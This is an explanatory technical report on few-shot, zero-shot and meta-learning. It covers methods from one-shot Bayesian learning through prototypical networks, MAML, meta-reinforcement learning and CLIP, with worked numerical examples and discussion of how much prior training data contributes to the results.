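# Few-shot, zero-shot and meta-learning in machine learning

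## What do few-shot, zero-shot and meta-learning mean?

In few-shot learning, a machine learning system must do a new task after seeing only a handful of examples. In zero-shot learning, the system gets no examples, only a description or an instruction. Meta-learning, often called "learning to learn", is one way to prepare a system for few-shot learning. Developers train the system on many tasks so that it needs few examples to learn a new one.

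Few-shot, zero-shot and meta-learning are motivated mostly by how expensive labelled data is. The standard way to get a computer to recognise bird species, or to sort complaints by topic, is to collect many examples, have people label each one with the right answer, and train on the result. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) puts the usual requirement for language tasks at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. No such collection exists for most tasks people might want done.

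### The basic terms

A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and produces an output, such as a label or the next word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, the language model that Brown and colleagues built at OpenAI, has 175 billion of them. A labelled example is an input paired with its correct output, and a "shot" is one labelled example of a new task.

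Pretraining is training on a large general dataset before anyone has chosen the new task. For a language model, this means predicting the next word across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the new task, and it changes the model's parameters. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged. The user writes a few examples in the prompt, which is the model's input, and the model continues the pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical example, a list of English words with their French translations that ends at "cheese", which the model should translate as "fromage".

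### One-shot learning and the episode

The phrase "one-shot learning" comes from computer vision. In 2006, *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories*, by Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona, showed that a program could learn something useful about a category of object from a handful of images, sometimes from just one. The method was Bayesian. The program started with a probability distribution over possible models of a category, which encoded what categories tend to look like, and updated it using the new images. The starting distribution came from categories the program had already learned from many images, namely spotted cats, faces and airplanes. One-shot learning has therefore relied on earlier learning from the start, and the paper's central claim was that knowledge of old categories helps with new ones, even very different ones.

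A decade later, *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) set out the kind of test that much later work adopted, N-way K-shot classification. The system gets K labelled examples of each of N classes that it has never trained on. These N × K examples are the support set. The system must then assign a separate batch of unlabelled items, the query set, to the N classes. In a 5-way 1-shot task, for example, it might get one labelled photograph of each of five bird species and then have to identify the species in other photographs. Random guessing has an expected accuracy of 1/N, which is 20% for five classes and 5% for twenty.

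In image classification, K is the number of labelled examples per class, so a 5-way 5-shot task supplies 25 labelled images. But in a language model's prompt, K is the total number of examples, so a 5-shot prompt contains five.

One such task, with its support and query sets, is an episode. A single episode is a poor measure of a system because the score depends on which classes and images were drawn. Evaluators therefore draw hundreds of random episodes from classes they kept out of training and report the mean accuracy on the query sets. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) ran 600 test episodes on miniImageNet, a collection of small colour photographs. Their system averaged 49.4% on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 68.2% on 5-way 5-shot tasks, with 95% confidence intervals of less than one percentage point either way.

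Those narrow intervals describe the mean over 600 episodes. The 1-shot interval of ±0.78 points implies a standard deviation of nearly ten points for a single episode (0.78 ÷ 1.96 × √600), so the same system would score below 40% or above 59% on roughly a third of the 1-shot tasks. This wider spread is the relevant one for someone with a single problem to solve.

### Two things called zero-shot

The idea of learning a class without examples appeared in 2008 under other names. In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) gave the system a description of the new task instead of examples, and tested this on character recognition and on a ranking problem from drug discovery. At the same conference, Ming-Wei Chang and colleagues presented "dataless classification" for text. The term "zero-shot learning", a play on "one-shot", came a year later in a paper by Mark Palatucci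 and colleagues.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) gave a clear early example of zero-shot learning in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, along with a table of how strongly people associate each animal with 85 attributes. Their system learns to detect the attributes from photographs of some of the animals. Given a photograph of one of the other animals, it estimates which attributes are present and picks the animal whose description fits best. The system trains on no images of these other animals, but it still needs a description of each one, which people had to supply.

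In 2019 "zero-shot" acquired another meaning. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, and reported that it could do tasks "zero-shot", meaning without any change to its parameters or architecture for the task. For instance, it answered questions about a document without using any of the benchmark's 127,000-odd training examples. The researchers had not removed question answering or translation from the pretraining data. In fact, they hoped the model would learn tasks from demonstrations that occur naturally in text, and they printed several from their 40 gigabytes of web pages, such as a news item that quotes a politician in French and then gives the English.

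A year later, Brown and colleagues clarified the terms because people were also using "zero-shot transfer" for prompts that contained worked examples. They defined a zero-shot prompt as one that contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. Textbooks have kept these definitions, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that zero-shot learning involves no "learning" in the traditional sense.

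A demonstration in a prompt may help the model do the task, or it may only clarify what the user wants, so the gap between zero-shot and one-shot scores is hard to interpret. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash. Even a person could not be sure which columns to include, and one sample table would clarify that without adding to their knowledge of sprinting.

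The two uses of "zero-shot" also differ in scope. When Lampert and colleagues wrote that a class had no training images, they were referring to all the data the system had trained on. Calling a prompt zero-shot means only that the prompt itself contains no examples of the task. The pretraining text may contain thousands of them or none.

### Learning to learn

Meta-learning is the oldest of the three ideas. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich applied simulated evolution to the learning procedure itself, so that programs evolve, the method that evolves them also evolves, and so on. In 1998 Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt gave a testable definition in their collection *Learning to Learn*. A system learns to learn if its performance on each task improves with more examples of that task, as in ordinary learning, and also with the number of tasks it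 has seen.

Training by episodes fits this definition well. Vinyals and colleagues reasoned that training conditions should match test conditions, so each training step uses a small task drawn from the training classes and adjusts the parameters to improve the answers on that task's query set. Methods differ in what carries over to the next task. Snell and colleagues learn how to measure the similarity of two images, while Ravi and Larochelle (2017), in *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning*, learn the rule that updates a classifier's parameters.

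Brown and colleagues extended the term "meta-learning" to GPT-3. They describe pretraining as an outer loop in which the model acquires skills, and in-context learning as an inner loop that takes place as the model processes a prompt. The pretraining text is not divided into tasks, so any tasks it contains are mixed in with other text. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

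Some later writers have been less careful. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, follows the same neutral definition but warns that practitioners often use "in-context learning" for cases where the model seems to learn a new task. *Agentic Large Language Models* says the examples in a prompt "activate the right parts of the model", which is much closer to recognition. The word "learning" in the name is not evidence for either reading, and much of the dispute over few-shot results in language models is about whether the model is learning a task or recognising one.

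### Two ways to count the data

"Few-shot" refers only to examples per new task, meaning the data that a system uses on the new task itself, either the support set or the examples in the prompt. It does not refer to total training data, which is everything the system has trained on before and during the new task. Brown and colleagues also use "sample efficiency" to refer to examples per new task, although the phrase could fairly describe either count. A system can use little data by one count and a great deal by the other.

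| Setting | What comes with the new task | Do the parameters change? | Did earlier training exclude the new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, described class | A description, no labelled examples | No | Yes, by design |
| N-way K-shot classification | K labelled examples per class, often 1 or 5 | In some methods | Yes for the classes, by design |
| Zero-shot prompt | An instruction | No | Not necessarily |
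| Few-shot prompt | Typically 10 to 100 examples for GPT-3 | No | Not necessarily |
| Fine-tuning a language model | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples | Yes | Not necessarily |

In the 5-way 1-shot task on miniImageNet, a model gets one labelled image from each of five new classes, after training on tens of thousands of images from other classes. Vinyals and colleagues made the dataset from ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, so that researchers could run experiments quickly on modest machines. It has 100 classes with 600 images each. They trained on 80 classes and tested on the other 20. Snell and colleagues used Ravi and Larochelle's division, with 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.

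Under that division, each new task has 5 × 1 = 5 labelled example images. The earlier training used 64 × 600 = 38,400 labelled images from other classes, or 7,680 for each example in the new task. The 9,600 images in the validation classes could also be counted. Training doesn't use them to adjust the parameters, but Snell and colleagues stopped training when the loss on validation data stopped improving, so those images influenced the final system.

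The gap is far wider for language models. GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but its prompt holds at most 2,048, or about one token for every 146 million in pretraining.

One reasonable argument for ignoring the larger number is that the earlier training happens only once. If a team uses one miniImageNet system for a thousand new tasks, the 38,400 images average about 38 per task, and a biologist who needs a classifier quickly cares about how many photographs she has to label herself. The argument for counting everything is that the system's performance may come mostly from the earlier data. In that case, a good score on five images partly reflects the earlier 38,400. François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills relative to prior knowledge and experience, so he would want to count both sets of images.

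An experiment by Vinyals and colleagues suggests that the kind of earlier data matters, as well as the amount. They removed 118 classes from ImageNet, trained a standard image classifier on the rest, and used its internal features to solve 5-way 1-shot tasks on the removed classes. Accuracy was 87.6% when the 118 classes were chosen at random, but 59.8% when they were all the dog classes. Each new task had five examples in both cases. Some of the drop must come from the similarity between dog breeds. But a classifier that has never trained on dogs is also unlikely to have learned what distinguishes a terrier from a spaniel, and five photographs provide little information for learning the difference.

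The rest of this report covers how each method turns a few examples, or none, into a working answer, how well it performs and with how many examples, and how much of the result comes from data the system had already trained on.

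## How does a system learn to learn from many small tasks?

Meta-learning runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the system learns one small task using only that task's support set. In the outer loop, the training procedure adjusts the system's parameters so that the same inner loop would have scored better on the task's query set. Over many tasks, the parameters come to encode what helps with new tasks of the same general kind. At test time, only the inner loop runs.

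Researchers have used the outer loop to learn a measure of similarity, so that the system classifies a new item by comparing it with labelled ones. They have also used it to learn starting parameters from which the system can learn a new task well with a little ordinary training. Or they have used it to train a network with a memory until the network can learn a new task just by processing examples of it.

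### Comparing by distance

Suppose a system has one labelled photograph for each of five classes and must classify a new photograph. It could pick the labelled photograph that looks most similar, but comparing raw pixels works badly because two pictures of the same thing can differ in almost every pixel. Vinyals and colleagues got 23.0% accuracy this way on 5-way 1-shot tasks from miniImageNet, where guessing gets 20%. Their matching networks therefore first pass each image through an embedding function, a neural network that turns the image into a list of numbers. The outer loop trains this function on many episodes so that images of the same class get similar lists.

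A matching network then takes a weighted vote among the support examples:

prediction for query x = Σᵢ a(x, xᵢ) · yᵢ

Here xᵢ is a support example, yᵢ is its label and a(x, xᵢ) is its weight. The weights come from the cosine similarity of the embeddings, which depends only on the angle between them. A softmax (exponentiate each similarity, then divide by the total) makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The support set serves as the classifier, so the system can handle a new class without changing any parameters.

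Snell and colleagues simplified this. Their prototypical network averages the embeddings of each class's support examples into a single point, the prototype, and measures the squared distance D from the query to each prototype. With two classes, the probability of class A is:

P(A) = exp(−D(A)) / (exp(−D(A)) + exp(−D(B)))

For example, suppose the embeddings are points in a plane. Class A has support points (1,1) and (3,1), and class B has (6,5) and (8,5). The prototypes are the averages, (2,1) for A and (7,5) for B. A query at (4,3) has a squared distance of 2² + 2² = 8 from A's prototype and 3² + 2² = 13 from B's. The probability of A is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−5)), or 0.993. It is this high even though the query is only moderately closer to A (2.8 units against 3.6), because the formula squares the distances and then exponentiates them. With ordinary distances the probability would be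 0.685.

The choice of distance matters a good deal. A matching network with cosine similarity would narrowly assign the same query to class B, 0.507 to 0.493, because all four support points lie in roughly the same direction from the origin. This toy case overstates the problem, since a real embedding function adapts during training to the measure used. But Snell and colleagues found that squared Euclidean distance gave much better results than cosine similarity for both kinds of network. They suspect the reason is that the mean of a class is the point with the smallest total squared distance to its members, which is not guaranteed to hold for cosine similarity.

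Squared distance also makes the classifier linear. If we expand the square and drop the term that is the same for every class, the score for a class with prototype c is 2c·x − c·c, which is linear in x. In the example, A's score is 4 × 4 + 2 × 3 − 5 = 17 and B's is 14 × 4 + 10 × 3 − 74 = 12. The difference of 5 is the same one that appeared in the exponent. A prototypical network therefore gets a linear classifier for new classes by averaging a few points. Five examples are too few to train a neural network, but they are often enough to estimate an average, provided the embedding function already separates the classes.

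Snell and colleagues also found that their networks did best when training episodes had the same number of shots as the test, but benefited from training on more classes than the test had. For 5-way 1-shot tests on miniImageNet, they trained with 30 classes per episode. They guess that the harder episodes force the embedding function to make finer distinctions. On Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, their network reached 96.0% accuracy on 20-way 1-shot tasks, against 93.8% for matching networks.

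These scores hold for new classes that resemble the training classes. Vinyals and colleagues also trained a matching network on Omniglot and tested it on handwritten digits from another dataset, with one example of each of the ten digits. Its accuracy was 72%, better than the 63% from an ordinary classifier's features but far below the same method's 93.8% on Omniglot tasks with twice as many classes. This was a fairly mild change, since both datasets consist of handwriting. The researchers say the method will stop working as new tasks move far from the training ones.

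### Learning a good starting point

Comparing examples suits classification but is hard to extend to problems such as controlling a robot. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which works with any model trained by gradient descent.

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. A loss function measures how wrong the model's outputs are, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Starting from random parameters, this takes many steps and many examples. MAML searches for starting parameters that can be adapted to a new task in one or a few steps, using only a handful of examples.

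Call the starting parameters θ. For each task i, the inner loop takes a step on the support set:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

L is the task's loss and α is the size of the step. The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted parameters θ′ᵢ on fresh examples from the same task, adds this up over a batch of tasks, and moves the starting point with its own step size β:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

The outer gradient is taken with respect to θ, the parameters before adaptation. It measures how a small change to θ would change the loss after adaptation.

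A simple example has one parameter, θ, and two tasks with loss (θ − a)², where a is 1 in task 1 and 3 in task 2. The parameter starts at 0, and both step sizes are 0.1.

| Step | Task 1 (a = 1) | Task 2 (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start, 2(θ − a) | −2 | −6 |
| Adapted parameter, θ′ = 0 − 0.1 × gradient | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gradient at the adapted parameter, 2(θ′ − a) | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| The same gradient with respect to θ (× 0.8) | −1.28 | −3.84 |

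The factor of 0.8 comes from θ′ = 0.8θ + 0.2a, where moving the starting parameter θ by one unit moves the adapted parameter θ′ by only 0.8. The two gradients in the last row add up to −5.12, and the outer step moves θ from 0 to 0.512.

For a real network, computing the equivalent of that 0.8 requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Without the 0.8, the example would move to 0.64. When Finn and colleagues left out the second derivatives on miniImageNet, 1-shot accuracy barely changed, from 48.70% to 48.07%, and the network computation ran about a third faster.

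If the updates continue, θ settles at 2, halfway between the two tasks' minima. Ordinary training on both tasks at once would also settle at 2, so this example doesn't show what MAML adds. The two methods give different results if the second task is four times as steep, with loss 4(θ − 3)². Ordinary training then settles at 2.6, close to the steep task's minimum, because errors on that task add more to the total loss. MAML settles at 1.4. One inner step covers 80% of the remaining distance on the steep task and only 20% on the shallow one, so starting near the shallow task's minimum gives a lower total loss after the step. Before any adaptation, the total loss is 10.4 from MAML's starting point and 3.2 from ordinary training's. After one step on each task, it is 0.51 for MAML and 1.66 for ordinary training.

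Finn and colleagues showed the same effect with sine waves. Each task was a curve with its own height and phase, and the model had to predict the rest of the curve from a few points. A network trained with MAML could adapt to a new curve from five points. Even when all the points fell in one half of the range, it could work out the other half, so it had evidently learned that the curves repeat. An ordinary network pretrained on the same curves and fine-tuned on the same points could not do this. The same input has a different correct output in each task, so a network that must fit all the curves at once can learn little beyond their average.

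The results were similar for simulated robots. A two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" had to run in a particular direction or at a particular speed, which changed from task to task. MAML adapted well after a single gradient step on 20 attempts (40 for one of the ant tasks). Ordinary pretraining did much worse, and in some cases it was worse than starting from random parameters. This is plausible because a robot that has practised running both forwards and backwards, with no signal about which is wanted, may not have learned to do either.

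MAML doesn't have the same advantage on images. It scored 48.7% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks and 63.1% on 5-shot ones, against 49.4% and 68.2% for prototypical networks. In *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge evidence that plain training on all the classes at once can do as well as either method. MAML's main attraction is the range of problems it can be applied to. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Challenges and Opportunities of Few-Shot Learning*, Gajic and Vhaduri (2025) describe a speech synthesiser that uses it to imitate a new speaker from a small number of samples. After ten adaptation steps, listeners rated its speech 3.45 out of 5, compared with 1.32 for a system without MAML and 4.54 for real recordings.

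### Learning through the network's internal state

MAML changes the model's parameters for every new task, but a recurrent network can adapt without changing them. It processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step and that can carry information about earlier items. Researchers can feed it a support set, one labelled example after another, then a query, and train it over many episodes to answer correctly. They reassign the class numbers in each episode (class 3 might be a sparrow in one and a gull in the next), so the network can't store the answers in its parameters and has to hold them in its state.

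Memory-augmented neural networks have a separate memory that the network can write to and search by content. Adam Santoro and colleagues applied them to one-shot learning in 2016, and *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (2017) credits that work with connecting the two fields. These networks scored lower than the other methods, however. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, Santoro's network got 82.8%, while MAML got 89.7% with a similarly simple network. One plausible reason is that a prototypical network has a built-in comparison procedure and MAML has gradient descent, whereas a memory network has to learn its own learning procedure.

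Newer versions use a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which can refer back to every earlier item in its input. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) trained one on sequences of labelled images followed by an unlabelled query. The images came from 30 small datasets covering ten subject areas, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy, and they held out one whole area for testing. Their system could match one trained on a single large dataset, and in some cases beat it. But the part that turns images into embeddings had already been trained on ImageNet, so the results can't be attributed to the small datasets alone.

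The same idea extends to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. The agent has to gather its own examples by exploring, rather than being given a support set, and exploring takes time that it could have spent earning reward. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent network to manage this trade-off. At each step the network receives its last action, the resulting reward, a flag for whether the attempt has ended, and its current observation. Its state carries over from one attempt to the next on the same task and resets when the task changes.

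The outer loop is ordinary, slow reinforcement learning that maximises the total reward over all attempts at a task. An agent that explores a maze in its first attempt and then heads straight for the target in later ones collects more reward than one that wanders every time. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that this objective trains the network to explore quickly without anyone having to program exploration. The slow learning sets the network's parameters so that they implement a fast learning procedure, which runs in the network's state.

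Duan and colleagues tested this on multi-armed bandits, a standard problem in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. Given ten pulls on five machines, their network earned 6.7 on average. Random play earned 5.0, and the Gittins index, a classic strategy that is optimal for a closely related version of the problem, earned 6.6. Over 500 pulls on 50 machines, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. To find out why the network fell behind, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it matched the strategy's performance. The original network could therefore represent a better way of learning, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

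On small random worlds with ten states and five actions, the pattern was similar. After ten attempts, the network scored 156.2 and the best hand-designed algorithm scored 150.2. After 100 attempts, the network was behind, 1,913.7 to 1,973.9. Its advantage when data was scarcest makes sense, because it had trained on thousands of similar worlds and could commit to a plan early.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, uses the same approach at a much larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The agent sees the world through a first-person camera and gets a reward only while it satisfies a stated goal. Each task has its own rules for how objects interact. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and be replaced by a purple cube and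 a new black cube. Some of these rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each and keeps its memory from one to the next.

Three ingredients beyond the RL² recipe mattered:

- **Memory.** A plain recurrent network could not adapt in this world. A transformer, which can look back at individual past moments, did best.
- **Choice of tasks.** Most randomly drawn tasks are too hard or too easy to teach anything. The training system compared the agent's score on each candidate task with that of a player that does nothing, to check whether the task was worth training on. In another version it kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to be falling furthest short.
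- **A smaller teacher.** The large network, with 265 million parameters in its transformer, spent its first four billion steps partly imitating a network with 23 million.

The resulting agent could, within minutes, solve hand-written tasks it had never trained on. In a comparison with trained human players, it adapted on a similar timescale. The four billion steps are only the first phase of training. The agent receives 7.5 observations a second, so if a step is one observation, that phase alone is about 17 years of continuous play.

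### Learning the learning rule

AdA's learning procedure is stored in a network's parameters and works only inside that network. Researchers have also tried to extract a rule that can train other agents. Reinforcement learning algorithms normally use a formula, designed by people, for how an agent should change after each reward. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the basic concepts in those formulas, such as the value function, an estimate of future reward.

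Five years later, a Google DeepMind team published a much stronger answer in *Nature*. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain the design on the project's page, *disco rl*. They replaced the formula with a neural network, the meta-network, which takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss that the agent trains on. The agent also makes some extra predictions with no set meaning, which the meta-network can learn to use. The meta-network starts out random, and so does the learning rule it defines. The researchers then run a large population of agents, each in its own environment, all learning by the shared rule. They measure how well the agents do and adjust the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance.

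One version of the learned rules, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games and tested on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Adding those collections to the training set produced Disco103, and both versions were tested on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The learned rules beat or came close to the best existing algorithms on a number of benchmarks, including games with very different screens and controls from those used in training. The rules improved with more, and more varied, training environments. The extra predictions anticipated upcoming events, such as large rewards.

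The team describes its tests on new games as "zero-shot", which could mislead because only the learning rule stays fixed. Each new game still needs a new agent that learns from its own experience, which may take a great deal of play. A better rule can reduce the amount, but Disco57 doesn't pick up an unfamiliar game in a few minutes as AdA does. It is also unclear how best to find such rules. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complain of a severe lack of comparisons between the approaches.

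### Why earlier tasks reduce the examples needed

All of these methods rely on old tasks having something in common with new ones. Statisticians can calculate how much this helps in a simple setting, where each task is to predict a quantity from d input features using a linear formula. The learner has to estimate d coefficients, and with n examples its error, compared with the best possible predictor, is on the order of d/n. With 1,000 features, it needs thousands of examples.

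Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, asked what happens if all the tasks depend on the features only through the same k combinations of them, where k is much smaller than d. These combinations are the shared representation. The learner estimates them from T earlier tasks with n₁ examples each, and then uses n₂ examples of the new task to fit just k coefficients. Its error is on the order of:

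dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂

The first part is the error in the representation, which takes about d × k numbers to describe and which the learner estimates from all n₁T earlier examples together. The second part is the error in fitting the new task once the representation is learned. Because the learner has already used the old tasks to find which features matter, it needs the new examples only to estimate how much each feature counts.

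Suppose there are d = 1,000 features, k = 10 combinations, T = 100 earlier tasks and n₁ = 1,000 examples of each earlier task. With 100 examples of the new task, the error is 10,000/100,000 + 10/100 = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A learner trained only on the new task would need 5,000 examples to reach the same error, since 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. The earlier tasks therefore reduce the number of examples needed for the new task by a factor of 50.

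Learning the representation takes 100,000 earlier examples and saves only 4,900 on each new task. Someone who had to collect all the data from scratch would need about twenty-one new tasks before the total savings exceeded 100,000 examples, and each task after that would save another 4,900. If the earlier data already exists, the savings begin with the first new task. The earlier data also limits accuracy, because the error from the representation stays at 0.1 however many new examples arrive, unless the learner goes back and improves the representation. A learner using only the new task's data would reach an error of 0.1 with 10,000 examples.

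These figures indicate only the rough scale of the saving, because the formula leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor. The theorem behind it also requires n₁ to be considerably larger than d, and here the two are equal. This condition means that each earlier task must have enough data to be learned by itself. Many meta-learning benchmarks instead use episodes with a few images each, so the linear theorem fits learning from big datasets and then adapting to a small one better than it fits learning from many tiny tasks.

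It also assumes that the shared representation exists, that the earlier tasks are varied enough to use all k combinations, and that their inputs cover the range of the new task's inputs. The tasks must be varied because a learner can't discover a combination that none of its tasks depended on. Assuming only that all the tasks come from the same general distribution isn't enough, because earlier work had shown that the error can then stay on the order of 1/√T no matter how many examples each task has, so only more tasks would reduce it.

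The guarantee no longer holds if the tasks are unrelated. Suppose the new task depends on an eleventh combination of features that the learned representation leaves out. No number of new examples will recover that information while the representation stays fixed, so the learner would do better to start again from the raw features. The drop on digits after training on Omniglot reflects a mild mismatch between old and new tasks, and the drop on dog breeds in the ImageNet experiment reflects a sharper one. Too much variety among the old tasks can also hurt. Gajic and Vhaduri note that MAML can fail to find common knowledge when its source tasks are too diverse, and they describe an audio model, DeepASC, that addresses this by building both general and task-specific knowledge into the parameters that MAML initialises.

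## How can a model do a task it has no examples of?

Zero-shot methods work from a description, such as a list of attributes, a caption or an instruction. They depend on earlier training in which the system learned how descriptions relate to inputs. Without examples of a class, a prototypical network has no points to average, and MAML has no data for a gradient step.

### Describing a class by its attributes

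Lampert and colleagues used a table of animals and attributes that Daniel Osherson and colleagues published in 1991. The table lists attributes for each class rather than each photograph, so it has only 50 × 85 = 4,250 entries. Labelling each of the 30,475 photographs separately would have taken about 2.6 million labels.

They trained on 40 of the animals and tested on the other 10. Their better method, direct attribute prediction, trains one detector per attribute. The detector for stripes, for instance, learns from photographs of striped and unstriped animals among the 40. Given a new photograph x, the system scores each unseen class c:

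score(c) = ∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here aₘᶜ is the table's value of attribute m for class c. The numerator is the detector's probability for that value, and the denominator is how common the value is among the training classes.

Suppose the detectors give a photograph 0.9 for stripes and 0.7 for hooves, and 20% of the training animals have stripes and 40% have hooves. A zebra has both, so it scores 0.9/0.2 × 0.7/0.4 = 7.9. A tiger has stripes but no hooves and scores 0.9/0.2 × 0.3/0.6 = 2.3. A pig has hooves but no stripes and scores 0.1/0.8 × 0.7/0.4 = 0.2. The system therefore labels the photograph "zebra".

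On the ten held-out animals, the method was right 40.5% of the time, against 10% for guessing. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled photographs of those animals got 65.9%. Lampert and colleagues also tried an indirect method, which identifies the training animals a photograph resembles and reads the attributes off their rows, and it got 27.8%.

The formula multiplies the attributes as if each were separate evidence, so "swims", "flippers" and "ocean" count what is nearly one fact three times. The detectors also learn to predict attributes, which isn't quite the same job as telling classes apart. Later methods therefore skip the detectors and learn a single grid of weights, W, that scores how well an image fits a description:

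F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

θ(x) is the list of numbers that represents the image and φ(y) is the description of class y. Training adjusts W until the right class tends to score highest. To add a new class, a user only has to supply its φ(y).

### When seen and unseen classes compete

In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) reran 13 of these methods under the same rules and found that some published scores were inflated. The main problem was that researchers had started taking image features from ResNet, a network already trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, which included six of the ten "unseen" animals (the chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus).

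Xian and colleagues drew up new splits with no such overlap. On the animals, direct attribute prediction fell from 57.1% to 44.1%, and the best method on the old split fell from 80.6% to 53.0%. The new split also tests different animals, which may be harder to classify, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. On a bird dataset where only one of the 50 test classes overlapped, scores barely changed, as expected if leakage had inflated the old scores. But on aPY, a mixed set of objects and animals, seven of the 12 test classes overlapped, yet nine of the 13 methods did better on the clean split, possibly because the dataset is small and unbalanced.

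Two methods had also reported results on only 10 scene classes, although the standard test has 72. One of them dropped from 74.5% to 54.5% on the full set.

Even a clean split gives the system a hint it wouldn't have in real use, because only unseen classes are possible answers. Generalised zero-shot learning removes the hint by allowing both seen and unseen classes as answers. In this setting, direct attribute prediction got 88.7% on photographs of seen animals and 0.0% on photographs of unseen ones, probably because the detectors learned from the seen animals, so their outputs tend to match a seen animal's description best. Methods that learn W did better but still lost most of their accuracy on unseen animals. ALE, one of the strongest, fell from 59.9% to 16.8% on unseen animals and got 76.1% on seen ones.

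Xian and colleagues combine the two accuracies, a and b, with a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either one is low. ALE's harmonic mean is 27.5, while its plain average would be 46.5.

Attributes also don't scale well, since nobody has filled in a table of them for the 21,000 classes of the full ImageNet. Xian and colleagues instead used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from Wikipedia text. On the roughly 20,000 classes outside the training set, the best method was right 0.96% of the time, which is nearly 200 times better than guessing but still too inaccurate to be useful.

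### Matching images with captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, an OpenAI model, on 400 million images with accompanying text collected from the web. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Both encoders output points in the same space, and training moves each image closer to its own caption and further from other captions.

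Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For image i, the loss is:

−log [ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) ]

Iᵢ and Tᵢ are the embeddings of the image and its caption, and the sum runs over every caption in the batch. The number s is a scale learned during training and capped at 100. The loss is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the other 32,767. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and CLIP is trained to minimise the average of the two.

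Radford and colleagues first trained a network to write the captions, but it learned slowly because people can describe the same picture in many ways. A simpler network that predicted only which words appeared learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times faster, and switching to the matching task made training another four times more efficient.

To classify a photograph, a user turns each class name into a caption such as "a photo of a dog". The classifier applies the same softmax over the candidate captions, a formula that *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) also sets out. Suppose the photograph's similarity is 0.30 to the dog caption and 0.25 to the cat caption. With a scale of 100 these become 30 and 25, and the probability of "dog" is:

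exp(30) / (exp(30) + exp(25)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5)) = 0.993

Without the scale, the probability would be 0.51. The probability also depends on the list of candidates. If the user adds "wolf" and its similarity is 0.29, the probability of "dog" drops to 0.73. With only the original two candidates, a photograph of a bicycle with similarities of 0.15 and 0.10 would also be classified as "dog" with probability 0.993.

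As in a prototypical network, the result is a linear classifier, but each class's point comes from a sentence instead of an average of photographs. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier attempt of this kind. That matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

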